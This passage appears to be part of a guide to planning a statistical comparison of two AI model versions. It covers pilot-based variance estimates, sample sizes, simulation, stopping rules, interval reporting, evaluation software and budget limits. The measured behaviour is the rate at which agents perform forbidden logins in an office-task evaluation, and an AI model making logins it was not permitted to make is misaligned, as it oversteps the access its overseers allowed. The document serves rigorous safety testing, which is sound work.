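The evaluator needs the variances before choosing the number of items. Results from earlier versions of the model are the easiest source, if someone saved them item by item. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested how well earlier results predict the noise in a later evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, the paper used ten earlier submissions to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For designs with at least two repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other submissions. Predictions from three earlier submissions were almost as accurate.

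Without earlier results, the evaluator needs a pilot with many families. In the same paper's tests on school mathematics, predictions from pilots with 15 to 24 source questions were usually within about 16% of the measured value, while those from pilots with six were up to 38% too low. The paper recommends at least 15 source questions. Its predictions are for single models' scores, so an evaluator planning a comparison should apply the same idea to differences between two earlier versions.

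For the office evaluation, a pilot could use 20 offices, with three runs per item by the predecessor and three by the version before it. This takes 360 runs and costs $9,000, plus $12,000 for the 60 items, which the evaluator can use again in the main test with fresh runs. Miller recommends including whole families in such a pilot, so that it captures the correlation within them. The calculation has three steps:

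1. For each item and version, calculate the variance between runs. Average these variances over the items for each version, then add the two averages. If the assumptions are right, the result is about 0.16.
2. Calculate the average difference between the versions in each office, find the variance of those averages across offices, and multiply it by three, the number of items per office. The result should be about 0.093.
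3. Subtract the run variance divided by three, about 0.053. The remaining 0.04 is the item variance, already adjusted for families.

Even 20 offices give only a rough estimate. If office averages are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the figure in step 2 runs from 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, so the item variance could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.15. At 0.15, the 276-item design would have only about 61% power, though its false clearance rate would still be near 5%.

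*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin for the pilot's uncertainty. Adding 25% gives 345 items and raises the cost to $138,000. Even if the correlation within offices were 1 instead of 0.5, the comparison would need only 343 items.

A small pilot is also a poor basis for giving some offices more runs than others, so it is safer to give each the same number. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that noisy variance estimates can make a tailored allocation less efficient than an equal one.

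### Simulating the analysis and writing the plan

The formulas assume that the average difference is roughly normal and that the standard error is accurate. To check this, the evaluator can simulate the whole evaluation:

1. Give each simulated office, and each item in it, its own rates of forbidden logins for the two models, with the variances and correlation from the pilot.
2. Generate yes-or-no results for every run.
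3. Analyse them with the exact code planned for the real data, including the clustered standard error and the rules for failed runs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times with a true difference of zero and 10,000 times with a true difference of 5 points.

The new model should pass at least 90% of the time in the first case and at most 5% in the second. If either rate misses its target, the evaluator can change the design before paying for any runs. Trying several item variances also shows how much the plan depends on the pilot.

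The evaluator then writes down the margin, the error rates, the number of items and runs, what counts as a family, and the scoring rule. The plan should also specify how to handle runs that crash.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to analyse the results once, after all the runs have finished. The evaluator can stop early to hold the new model back without raising the false clearance rate, but stopping early to clear it requires a sequential test. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed procedure, the old model stays in place if the new one fails the test. If the developer then repairs the new model, testing it again requires new data or a sequential design chosen in advance.

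### Running the comparison

The evaluator should rerun the predecessor, with both models in every session. Otherwise, a 3-point shift in the new model's favour would let a model that was 5 points worse pass 55% of the time. A shift of that size is about as large as the biggest Kaplan saw between servers.

A same-model control can reveal such shifts. The evaluator runs the predecessor eight times per item and divides the runs into two samples of four, spread over different sessions. Averaging both samples also makes the main comparison more precise. If each model contributes half of the run variance, the variance per item is

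0.04 + 0.08/4 + 0.08/8 = 0.07

and the comparison needs 240 items instead of 276. The design costs $120,000, or $9,600 more than the version without a control. The two predecessor samples should differ by less than about 2.5 points in 95% of evaluations. The plan should say what happens if they don't, for example that the evaluator will look for a fault and repeat all the runs.

### Reporting an interval whatever the outcome

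Both designs have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 90% confidence interval extends 2.8 points either side of the observed difference. Three possible results show how to report it:

| Observed difference (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.8 to +3.8 | The new model is less than 5 points worse |
| +3 | +0.2 to +5.8 | Inconclusive |
| +8 | +5.2 to +10.8 | The new model is more than 5 points worse |

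In the second row, the new model is probably worse than the predecessor, but the data don't show whether it is worse by more than the margin. Reporting only "failed" would leave this out. The code-editing study similarly reports unclear comparisons as estimates with intervals. For one model, changing the wording seemed to make a difference of 27.6 points. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect for that model was 34.9 points, so it could neither establish nor rule out an effect of 27.6.

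### Software

No package described here covers the whole plan. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that uses item-by-item results to calculate confidence intervals and sample sizes and to run paired tests. Its standard sample-size formula compares two proportions and assumes independent items.

The library can also estimate power by simulation, using a correlation setting called rho. Rho is the share of items on which the two models' results are linked because the item is easy or hard for both. This correlation usually reduces the number of items needed, whereas correlation within families increases it. The office correlation of 0.5 is the within-family kind, so an evaluator who entered it as rho would probably get a sample that was too small. Chandrahas describes the setting as a simplification and its results as indicative.

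A separate function in the library, cluster_ci, resamples whole families, but it only analyses existing results. The documentation for *evalci* version 0.1.0 lists no option for a margin. An evaluator could give cluster_ci the item-by-item differences and compare the upper limit of a 90% interval with the margin. With a 95% interval, the false clearance rate is 2.5%, and the design with four runs per item needs 337 items instead of 275.

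Simulation is more flexible for planning with families and repeated runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, argues that classical power formulas fail when an evaluator sends the same queries repeatedly. It points to simr, an R package that simulates data and fits the same mixed model planned for the analysis. The standard tests in simr compare an effect with zero, so the evaluator has to add the comparison with the margin.

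*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) provides a calculator for evaluations graded by language models. The evaluator enters the variances, and the calculator returns how many items and judges are needed. With too few judges, the evaluation can't reach the target precision however many items it includes. The calculator is useful when disagreement between graders is a large source of noise, but the evaluator still has to choose the margin.

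### When the budget is too small

If the evaluator has only $50,000, that pays for 123 items in 41 offices, with four runs per item and no same-model control. The standard error rises to 2.55 points, and an unchanged model passes the 5-point test only 62% of the time.

With 123 items, widening the margin to 7.5 points gives 90% power. The developer must then disclose that the evaluation was designed to rule out a worsening of 7.5 points and that the original aim was 5. This makes sense only if the developer could tolerate a rise from about 24% to more than 31%.

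The evaluator could limit the claim to the exact items tested, in which case the variance between items no longer matters. The evaluator would then need 549 runs per model, which 50 items with 11 runs each would provide for $37,500. The result could show that the new model is less than 5 points worse on those 50 tasks, but it would provide little evidence about other offices.

**The evaluator can keep the margin and accept the risk of an inconclusive result.** The evaluator runs the 123 items and tests against the 5-point margin. The chance of false clearance stays at 5%, but an unchanged model fails the test 38% of the time. If the result is inconclusive, the developer can keep using the predecessor while finding money for a second stage with more offices. The plan must allow for this second stage from the start.

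The third option seems best when the margin comes from an estimate of harm, since a smaller budget doesn't make the harm more tolerable.
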